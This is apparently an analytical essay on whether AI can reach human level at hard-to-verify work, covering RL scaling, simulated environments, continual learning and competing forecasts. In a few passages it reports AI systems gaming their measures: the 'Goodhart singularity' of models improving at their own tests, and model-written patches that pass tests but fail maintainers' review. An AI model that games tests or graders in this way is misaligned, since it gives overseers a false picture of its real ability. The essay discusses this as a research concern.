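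Reed thinks that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that models are uneven because they become good at whatever they get to practise. AI companies have plenty of material for practising code, because the text of a program is the program. For most other jobs they have descriptions, commentary and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes. Github is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of start-up funding. He compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In his experience, Claude can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't much good at choosing a winning strategy.

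Reed gives two reasons why simulations can't replace real-world practice. The first is that researchers in a sealed data centre couldn't tell whether the simulated practice was working. If they wanted Claude 9 to be better than Claude 8 at winning a presidential election, they could check its score on an election benchmark, but not whether voters would elect it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed's "Goodhart singularity" is a period in which an isolated AI seems to approach superintelligence but is really getting better at its own tests. The patches that passed METR's tests but not the maintainers' review are a small example of this problem.

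The second reason, which Reed calls more speculative, draws on an idea associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by what they buy, and much of this information doesn't exist until someone offers them something to buy. A simulator can't contain customers' reactions to a new product, however intelligent the simulator's designer is, because the customers haven't reacted yet. Reed concludes that the data has to come from putting models to work throughout the economy.

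Reed allows some exceptions. An AI company is its own customer for code and for some marketing, communications and legal work, so it can see how well its models do that work. It could also recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he thinks this would be slow and very expensive.

There is more data than Reed suggests. Courts publish judgments and many of the arguments that led to them, and companies keep emails, contracts and accounts that record their work. Much of this is private, but an AI company can try to buy it.

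The argument from Hayek is weaker when applied to human level than to superintelligence. A person opening a café doesn't know how customers will react to the menu either. She learns from their reactions after opening, with only one café to learn from. If a model could learn as fast as she does once it was at work, the lack of data beforehand wouldn't make it worse than her. Reed is right that a model can't get customers' reactions inside a sealed data centre, but sample efficiency matters again once the model is at work.

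### Simulated workplaces

The first reply to Patel and Reed is that AI will build the missing training environments. Reed reports that Mechanize, which sells such environments, says each one takes an engineer a week and addresses a single failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 failures would take one engineer about 200 years. If a model could do each week's work in an hour, a company could afford to cover far more jobs.

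But many parts of a job are too small and too local to be worth even that. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was easy to train for. Patel argues that her laboratory shouldn't have to train a model for it. Other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and the small tasks change from week to week, but a human assistant learns each one after a few corrections. Zhang reports a similar concern from Millidge, who expects that in many fields AI could learn the work in theory but nobody will assign it the computing power.

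Developers also have to decide how realistic a simulation should be. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with two people from the environment company Prime Intellect, describes this as choosing which parts of a complex system to imitate crudely and which to simulate in full. A simulated café could have a realistic till and supplier catalogue, but realistic customers are harder to create. If another language model plays them, they will want whatever that model predicts café customers want.

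A developer could vary the simulated customers instead of trying to match real ones accurately. For example, customers might hate the soup in one café and buy only soup in another. A model that practised in thousands of such cafés couldn't succeed by memorising one set of tastes, so RL would reward it for finding out what its current customers wanted. This is a better use of simulation because the simulated town doesn't have to match a real one. But real customers may still differ from simulated ones in ways the developer never thought to vary.

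Roboticists call the difference between success in a simulation and success in the world the sim-to-real gap. In Patel's September discussion, Millidge named this gap as the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. In that scenario, AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but something still stops it from working elsewhere. He thinks this is unlikely, because RL already produces some of the generalisation needed. Schulman agreed about the scenario and added that models' worse judgement and trouble checking their own work keep holding them back. Several times, he has seen a new model amaze people and then start to feel dumb after a month or so of use.

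That is some evidence that impressive results overstate how well models will do in daily work. It doesn't show that simulation is the cause, since people would also notice more mistakes over a month if the model had trained only on real tasks.

### Human records and pooled experience

A model can learn part of a skill before RL begins. According to Zhang, Millidge said that mid-training, in which models learn from large amounts of synthetic reasoning between pretraining and RL, already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. Records of human work could give a model a similar head start in other jobs. If they raised its chance of success from 0.1% to 10%, each attempt would provide about 41 times as much information, by the information formula.

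Practice lets a learner try different choices, but records show only the results of the choices people made. A café's accounts show that the owner raised prices in May and that sales fell in June, but not what sales would have been if she hadn't. With records from enough cafés, a learner can start to separate the effects of prices from those of the weather, but it will still have trouble with any strategy that no owner has tried.

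Experience from many copies of a model would add to these records. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests thinking about all the copies at work instead of a single one. Some copies could report which skills they lacked, and others could build training environments for those skills. Even if the copies together needed 1,000 times more experience than a person, they might learn faster because tens of thousands of them would be gathering it.

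This depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose a person learns a job in one year, and all the copies' experience is equally useful and immediately shared:

| Experience needed, compared with a person | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | 5 weeks | 9 hours |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 100 years | 1 year |

If the commenter's figure is right, pooling easily solves the problem. If Patel's is right, matching one person's progress takes a million copies in the same job, and few jobs have room for that many. Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

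Pooling data from existing cafés weakens the café example, because an AI company wouldn't have to open cafés itself or lose money on the ones that failed. If 10,000 owners took advice from the same model and shared their accounts, the company would collect 10,000 café-years of experience every year and would reach Ord's 100,000 in ten years. The owners wouldn't always follow the advice, and no two cafés would start from the same position, so the model would learn less from each result than from a repeated attempt in a simulator.

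This is also deployment across the economy, so Reed could accept all of it. One of his readers suggested that companies will start with industries where AI is easy to deploy and then train it on managers' feedback, much as RLHF uses raters' preferences. If so, we mostly learn from Reed's argument where the data will come from and that getting it will take time. The argument doesn't show that models can't learn the jobs.

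### Learning within a long context

All the methods so far change the model's weights, but a model can also learn within a single session, because whatever it has read affects what it writes next. Patel says optimists use this to answer his point about sample efficiency. They argue that a company can tolerate very inefficient training because it trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. In their view, the important thing is how quickly the model learns within a session, which has been improving with more RL.

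The optimists suggest that six months on the job could fit into the context window. An employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day would get through 3.75 million words in 125 working days, or about 5 million tokens. Researchers have already found many ways to lengthen context windows, so fitting in that much text is plausible. Screen recordings would take up much more space.

A model that can hold the material in its context may still not use it well. Patel quotes a remark by Dario Amodei that performance may get worse if a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. If he is right, a model might need training on contexts that hold six months of work before it could use them properly, and nobody can run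 a model through thousands of six-month jobs.

Training on records could partly solve this problem. A developer could give a model six months of a company's real emails and ask what happened in the seventh. The model could read the emails in minutes, and a program could check many of its answers. This would train the model to use a long history, but not to decide what to try or whom to ask, because the emails would be the same whatever it did.

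A language model also loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. Patel has described writing essays with a model whose first few paragraphs are bad. He rewrites them, the model learns what he wants, and its suggestions become useful for the rest of that session. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the problem is how Patel uses the tools, and that much more work on them is possible. He is probably right about essay style, since Patel could save his corrections and have the model read them next time. Knowing how to recognise a macrophage, or how to tell that a client is about to leave, is harder to write down.

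Models may get better at keeping their own notes. In Sequoia Capital's interview, the people from Prime Intellect expect future models to learn to manage their context by storing material outside it and calling other models to work through parts of it. RL can train this directly, because a program can check whether the model finds the right note when it needs it. Patel thinks notes and long contexts won't be enough, because they preserve details, whereas people compress their experience into something more general. He also doubts that it is practical to maintain a store that grows with every token and every user.

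### Learning on the job

Continual learning would update a model's weights from its experience at work. Patel thinks the laboratories waste their best data by not doing this. He estimates that they use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and that almost none of this use improves the models, even though they work in real organisations and make real mistakes there.

The closest to an exception in 2026 is Composer, a model made by the coding-tool company Cursor. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, people from Cursor and its supplier Fireworks describe their own product. They say they started with an open model, trained it enough to be useful, released it to users quickly and then specialised it around how they used it. O'Neill says in Zhang's report that Cursor tests a version of the model on an internal benchmark every five hours, then releases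 it if it has improved and discards it if not.

So a company can learn from deployment within hours. But Composer works on code, where a developer can run the tests or see a user reject a change within minutes. All its users also share one set of weights, so it doesn't show that a model can learn the habits of a particular firm.

O'Neill reported catastrophic forgetting with that second kind of learning. When developers keep making small updates for a single company or task, models start to lose older general skills after a few hundred updates. This happens both when the model imitates examples and when it learns from another model's corrections to its attempts. RL causes less forgetting because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. A company that updated its copy of the model every five hours would reach 300 updates in about two months,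 when a new human employee would still be settling in.

Millidge described this as a tension between staying able to learn and keeping what has been learned. He said that if developers keep training a model from the same base, it eventually stops improving, so they train a new base. The three expected this cycle to speed up from a new model every three months to one every week, every day and finally every hour, at which point they would count continual learning as solved. O'Neill still regarded continual learning and the use of very long contexts as systematic weaknesses.

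In December 2025, Patel guessed that laboratories would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that it would take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. He has since become much more optimistic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His view changed because he now expects AI systems to automate AI research, not because he thinks elections are easy to simulate. He thinks the resulting progress will make models generally capable, including at learning.

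Reed had already objected to this route, asking how researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Patel gives a partial answer in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Researchers could test how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, which people still do much faster than AI, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. A program can score the video game test and run it thousands of times with new games.

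This is a good reply because it makes learning quickly a skill that models can practise through RL. But a game gives feedback within seconds and lets the player start again, which a court case doesn't. Nathan Lambert, who led the work that gave RLVR its name, is also more cautious. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, but doesn't expect this to make them dramatically different in nature.

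### Experience, relationships and events

Pooling and records work best when other people or other copies of the model have already had the experience a skill depends on. Examples include tax returns, insurance claims and most of what a café owner does. This work comes up thousands of times a day, and what one copy learns will usually help another, even in a different country.

Relationships are different because they can't be transferred through training data. Lyndon Johnson was effective in the Senate partly because he knew what each senator wanted and they knew him. But a new human employee starts without relationships too, so a model is worse off than a person only if it builds them more slowly, and there is little evidence about whether it does. The study in which AI beat professional canvassers covered only single conversations with strangers. Models may even have an advantage because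 they can be copied. If one copy handles a client's accounts well for a year, the client has some reason to trust another copy, though one copy that steals from a client will damage the reputation of them all.

Some skills depend on events that haven't happened yet. A financial regulator learns from crises that happen perhaps once a decade, and each differs from the last. Running more copies of a model won't make the next crisis come sooner. The commenter who proposed pooling gave war as an exception, since nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

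Generals and models both have very few wars to learn from. A model could read about every war on record, far more than any general will see, but it would still have to respond to a new one as it unfolds. For now, people seem to learn much more from each example.

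## How quickly the gaps could close

If RL needed a million times more computing power to bring a model to human level at a task, the gap wouldn't close soon. Premise 6 therefore depends on how much models improve with each increase in computing power, and on how fast developers can extend the training to new fields.

### Returns to computing power

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly in mathematics. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

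R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with computing power C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and a higher B makes the curve steeper.

The table shows three invented skills that all start at 20%, with B = 1:

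| Computing power C | Ceiling 60%, C_mid = 10 | Ceiling 95%, C_mid = 10 | Ceiling 95%, C_mid = 18.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 58% | 46% |
| 100 | 56% | 88% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 94% | 94% |

At C = 1, the two skills with C_mid = 10 are only three points apart, although one will end up far above the other. If the skill with the higher ceiling also improves more slowly, as in the last column, early test scores don't distinguish it from the skill that stops at 60%.

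Later data are more informative. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000, but that is only a doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same amount, also fits such data almost perfectly. In mathematics, that formula's predictions were reliable up to about twice the computing power covered by the fitted data. They were less reliable in coding and planning.

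Between C = 5 and C = 20, the invented skill with the 60% ceiling rises from 33% to 47%, or 6.7 points per doubling of C. A developer who assumes that this rate will continue would predict 53% at C = 40, where the true value is 52%, and 84% at C = 1,000, where the true value is 60%. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees steady gains of this kind on a wide variety of RL tasks. Those gains are good evidence about the next doubling or two, but not about where the skills will level off.

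A plateau isn't necessarily permanent, because the ceiling depends on the training method and the model. In one of Khatri and colleagues' set-ups, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the small one using only a sixth as much RL computing power. So a sceptic who sees a curve flatten still has to show that no other method would do better.

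All of this concerns mathematics and some code, where a higher pass rate means more correct answers. For legal memos, R would be the grader's score, which can keep rising after the memos have stopped improving, so the curve may not show where their quality levels off.

### Are the cheap gains over?

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that RL turns computing power into skill very inefficiently. He wrote that a gain that takes 100 times more computing power when a model in use reasons for longer typically takes 10,000 times more computing power in RL training.

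He got this ratio mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was about half as large, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. A later chart for o3 was roughly consistent with this ratio. It showed the score rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

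Ord thinks developers could afford such increases only because they started with so little RL. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He estimated that developers had already scaled RL up about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. Repeating that would multiply the total by roughly a million, which nobody can pay for. He therefore expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

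Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning productive. But it calls the data thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing-power axes, and points out that better algorithms change how much performance improves with added computing power. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, their best method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computing power, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training.

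Epoch AI also argues that longer reasoning doesn't stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the whole test cost about a third as much. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Some of the fall in price may come from small models that do well on benchmarks but are unreliable on other tasks.

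The size of Ord's effect is also disputed. He estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more RL. In the LessWrong discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, one commenter guessed that the exponent was 1.5 to 2 instead of 3, which would reduce the million to between 1,000 and 10,000. Their exchange also produced a plausible partial explanation for the effect, which is that answers get longer during training. R1's grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a developer who uses 100 times more compute gets only ten times as many steps. Limiting the length of answers would help, though Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers raise the ceiling on performance.

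Ord is probably right that RL in mathematics won't get another million-fold increase so cheaply. But models are mostly weak in fields where developers have done much less RL, so this matters less for the forecast than it first appears. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. Repeating that for 1,000 fields would take 100 million GPU-hours, or about three weeks on 200,000 chips. Month-long projects would need far more GPU-hours per attempt. But if RL improved models in a new field as much as it did in mathematics, a laboratory could afford the computing power.

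### The cost of covering every field

Tasks and graders are harder to supply. Suppose there are 1,000 fields of work and each needs 1,000 training tasks. If an expert takes seven hours to prepare a task, about as long as a professional took to do a GDPval task, preparing them all would take 7 million hours. If experts also make 10,000 one-hour comparisons per field to train graders, that adds 10 million hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the total is $1.7 billion. A leading laboratory could plausibly raise that, and several thousand experts could finish the work in about two years.

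The answer changes a lot if skill doesn't transfer well. If each field contains 20 kinds of work that have to be trained separately, the cost is $34 billion, and 8,500 experts would need 20 years. So people who accept the same costs can reasonably disagree about whether "every task" is a matter of spending enough money or will take decades, depending on how much transfer they expect.

More money and experts also can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as updating the grader as the model improves. Ten rounds of this would take 20 months if each took two months, or ten years if each had to wait a year for real results, as it might for business plans.

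Ord expects a further delay for jobs that require real-world experience. He thinks even a superintelligent system might take six months to 20 years to become competent at a senior level, depending on the job.

### How much can AI speed up AI research?

AI could shorten all of these estimates by finding better training methods and building the environments itself. The laboratories report a lot of progress towards this, but their figures measure very different things. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but he calls it a very weak criterion. Writing all of the code would be a further step, and so would doing 90% of a software engineer's whole job, which includes setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that turn code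 into machine instructions, have long "written" all the software that computers run.

The same problem applies to Anthropic's report that Claude made a training program run about 52 times faster. It doesn't mean that research gets 52 times faster, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, the whole process speeds up by

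1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If half of research is engineering and AI makes the engineering ten times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. Even instant engineering would only double the pace. If AI can make 90% of the work ten times faster, research goes 5.3 times faster.

The best evidence from 2026 suggests that the remaining share is still substantial. In the case studies using two unpublished papers, the agents managed the engineering but not the research. Anthropic's test of research judgement was more favourable to the models, but it used moments when its researchers had chosen badly. Ord doubts that programming is the bottleneck. He thinks researchers also need to spot the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and that progress could flatten as the work gets more complex, even if AI took over every part of it.

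Relying on automated research to close the gaps in hard-to-verify work is somewhat circular, since choosing a research question is itself hard-to-verify work. But AI research has an advantage over most sciences, because many ideas can be tested on a computer in days. Using Khatri and colleagues' curves, for example, an automated researcher could try a new RL method, stop halfway, and predict fairly well how the full run would end. This makes it much easier to search for better ways of training on mathematics, but to do the same for legal memos, the system would still need someone to judge the memos.

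### Sudden jumps or a broad rise

Progress on the remaining gaps will be hard to predict if skill at each kind of work stays low until somebody builds the right environment and then rises sharply, but if most skills rise together, the current trend is a better guide to when they will reach human level. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, tested which pattern holds across the labour market.

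The first version came out in April 2026. It used more than 17,000 evaluations of over 3,000 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work*. It projected success rates of 80 to 95% on most tasks by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). The July version, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), uses over 60,000 evaluations of more than 6,000 tasks and projects success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030.

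The researchers took their tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. They kept the tasks that involve text and on which a language model could plausibly save workers at least 10% of their time. Experienced workers scored the models' answers. A score of 7 means usable without edits, 8 means as good as an average worker's answer, and 9, the highest score, means superior quality. Most of these tasks have no automatic check, so the study measures performance on hard-to-verify work fairly directly.

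The researchers modelled the chance of a usable answer as

P(success) = Λ(α + δR + β log₁₀ T)

T is the time the task takes a person, R is the model's release date, and Λ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. δ is the rate of progress, and β measures how much harder long tasks are than short ones. A large negative β would mean that models succeed at nearly all short tasks and fail at nearly all long ones, so each new model would improve mainly on a narrow band of tasks.

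MIT researchers found that models' success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer (a slope, β, of −0.27) than they do in METR's data on software and research tasks (−1.08). If a model succeeds at 60% of 90-minute tasks, it would succeed at 53% of 15-hour tasks with the MIT slope and 34% with METR's. In the MIT data, newer models improved at both short and long tasks, and by similar amounts in nearly all groups of occupations, a pattern the researchers call a rising tide.

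Management tasks had a success rate of 56.0%, nearly the same as the 55.6% for computer and mathematical tasks, even though laboratories have concentrated much of their RL on mathematics and code. The average task in both groups takes a person more than two working days. Legal tasks had the lowest rate, at 49.8%. The comparison is imperfect because it combines models of different ages, and because the researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words, which suits a management memo better than a large program. Still, models don't seem to be improving only at checkable work.

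The study also shows how the same results can make progress look fast or slow. The length of task that models complete at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months, while their failure rate on tasks of a fixed length takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Success falls so little as tasks get longer that a slight improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which models succeed 60% of the time, which is why the researchers prefer the failure rate. At an 80% success rate, the models never got past tasks of about five minutes.

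Their figures imply that the odds of success grow about 1.4-fold each year. At that rate, a model that succeeds 90% of the time needs six or seven more years to reach 99%. The researchers themselves project that models could do most tasks almost perfectly, at the quality of an average worker, by 2035. They consider even that date aggressive, because they doubt that computing power can keep growing as it has.

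Progress may also have sped up since the data end in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's figures for open-ended programming imply that the odds of success rose about ninefold in the six months up to May 2026. A Claude model judged that work, and programming is Anthropic's main business, so the figure is not a reliable guide to the whole economy. But it differs too much from the earlier rate to ignore.

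The study leaves out work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, as well as any learning over months in a job. Models could therefore succeed on 97% of its tasks and still have several of the gaps that matter most for the forecast.

### What the forecasts predict

People who give dates for advanced AI often mean different events. The table includes the forecasts by Patel and O'Neill from the discussion of practice and one by the researcher Ege Erdil.

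| Forecaster | What they expect | When | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI that does software engineering from start to finish | In one or two years | February 2026 |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Within ten years (90% likely) | February 2026 |
| O'Neill | AI that works like a remote employee on month-long projects | In about one year, or two if it has to use a browser | September 2026 |
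| MIT researchers | Usable answers to most self-contained text tasks, 88 to 97% of the time | By 2030 | July 2026 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and at least double scientific progress | Median 2038 | July 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | 2025 |

The MIT researchers and Patel both name 2030, but they expect very different things by then. A model could give usable answers to nine out of ten short requests and still be far from the best expert in any field. The MIT researchers say the pace they measured is slower than the one Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project assumed in 2025. Erdil's date is the latest, partly because "full" automation has to include the part of every remote job that is hardest to automate. His definition is also the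 closest of these to human level at every task that doesn't need a body.

Definitions explain much less of the difference between Amodei and Ord, since a country of geniuses would presumably at least double the pace of scientific progress. Amodei gives a 90% chance of such a country by early 2036, while Ord's median implies a chance below 50% by then. Ord's 80% interval is also wide, running from about three years to more than 100.

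Amodei and Ord both name hard-to-verify tasks as a reason for doubt, but they give it very different weight. Amodei sets aside about 5% probability for events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and another 5% mainly for his doubt about hard-to-verify tasks. One of Ord's main reasons to expect a longer wait is that recent progress has been concentrated in tasks with checkable answers. He also thinks that scaling may slow, and that nobody knows how many abilities a model still lacks when it masters the latest benchmark.

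Amodei is confident largely because of the transfer he says Anthropic already sees. Ord should move his date earlier if outsiders confirm that transfer. But if they find that Claude has improved only at the kinds of open-ended work it was trained on, Amodei's 5% would look far too low.

Patel's forecast for 2030 depends mostly on how far and how fast AI automates its own development, including the parts of research that the agents in the case studies couldn't do.

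### Signs to watch for

Several of these disagreements should be easier to settle by the end of 2028. The thresholds below are rough, but each comes from a trend or forecast that people can check.

| By | Would favour the fast view | Would favour the slow view |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Models complete more than half of the Remote Labor Index projects | They complete less than 30% |
| End of 2027 | Workers accept over 90% of answers to 90-minute tasks in a repeat of the MIT study | They accept less than 80% |
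| February 2028 | Maintainers accept nearly all model-written patches that pass the tests | They still reject a third or more |
| September 2028 | AI does month-long office projects through a browser with little supervision | It does them only in software, or needs frequent rescue |
| End of 2028 | Agents answer the main questions of most unpublished papers to the authors' satisfaction | They still do only the engineering |

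The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8% in the middle of 2026. If the odds of success kept growing as fast as they had until then, the score would pass 50% in early 2027, so a score below 30% at the end of that year would mean a sharp slowdown. If the trend measured in the MIT study continued, the score on 90-minute tasks would reach about 85% by the end of 2027.

The patches are a test of Amodei's forecast for programming, where he is most confident. If the share that maintainers reject stays near METR's estimate of about half while test scores keep rising, graders are not improving fast enough to keep up with the models, even in the field with the best automatic checks.

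Developers could also publish scaling curves for hard-to-verify work, with outside experts grading the outputs blind at every stage. Grades for legal memos that were still rising after a 100-fold increase in RL computing power would be strong evidence that the gaps could close quickly. If the training score kept rising while the experts' grades stayed flat, more computing power wouldn't help until someone built a better grader for training.

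The test with unpublished papers bears most directly on Patel's date. If agents still can't tell at the end of 2028 which experiments are worth running, they will have about two years left to learn this and then, through automated research, bring models up to the level of the best experts in every other field.
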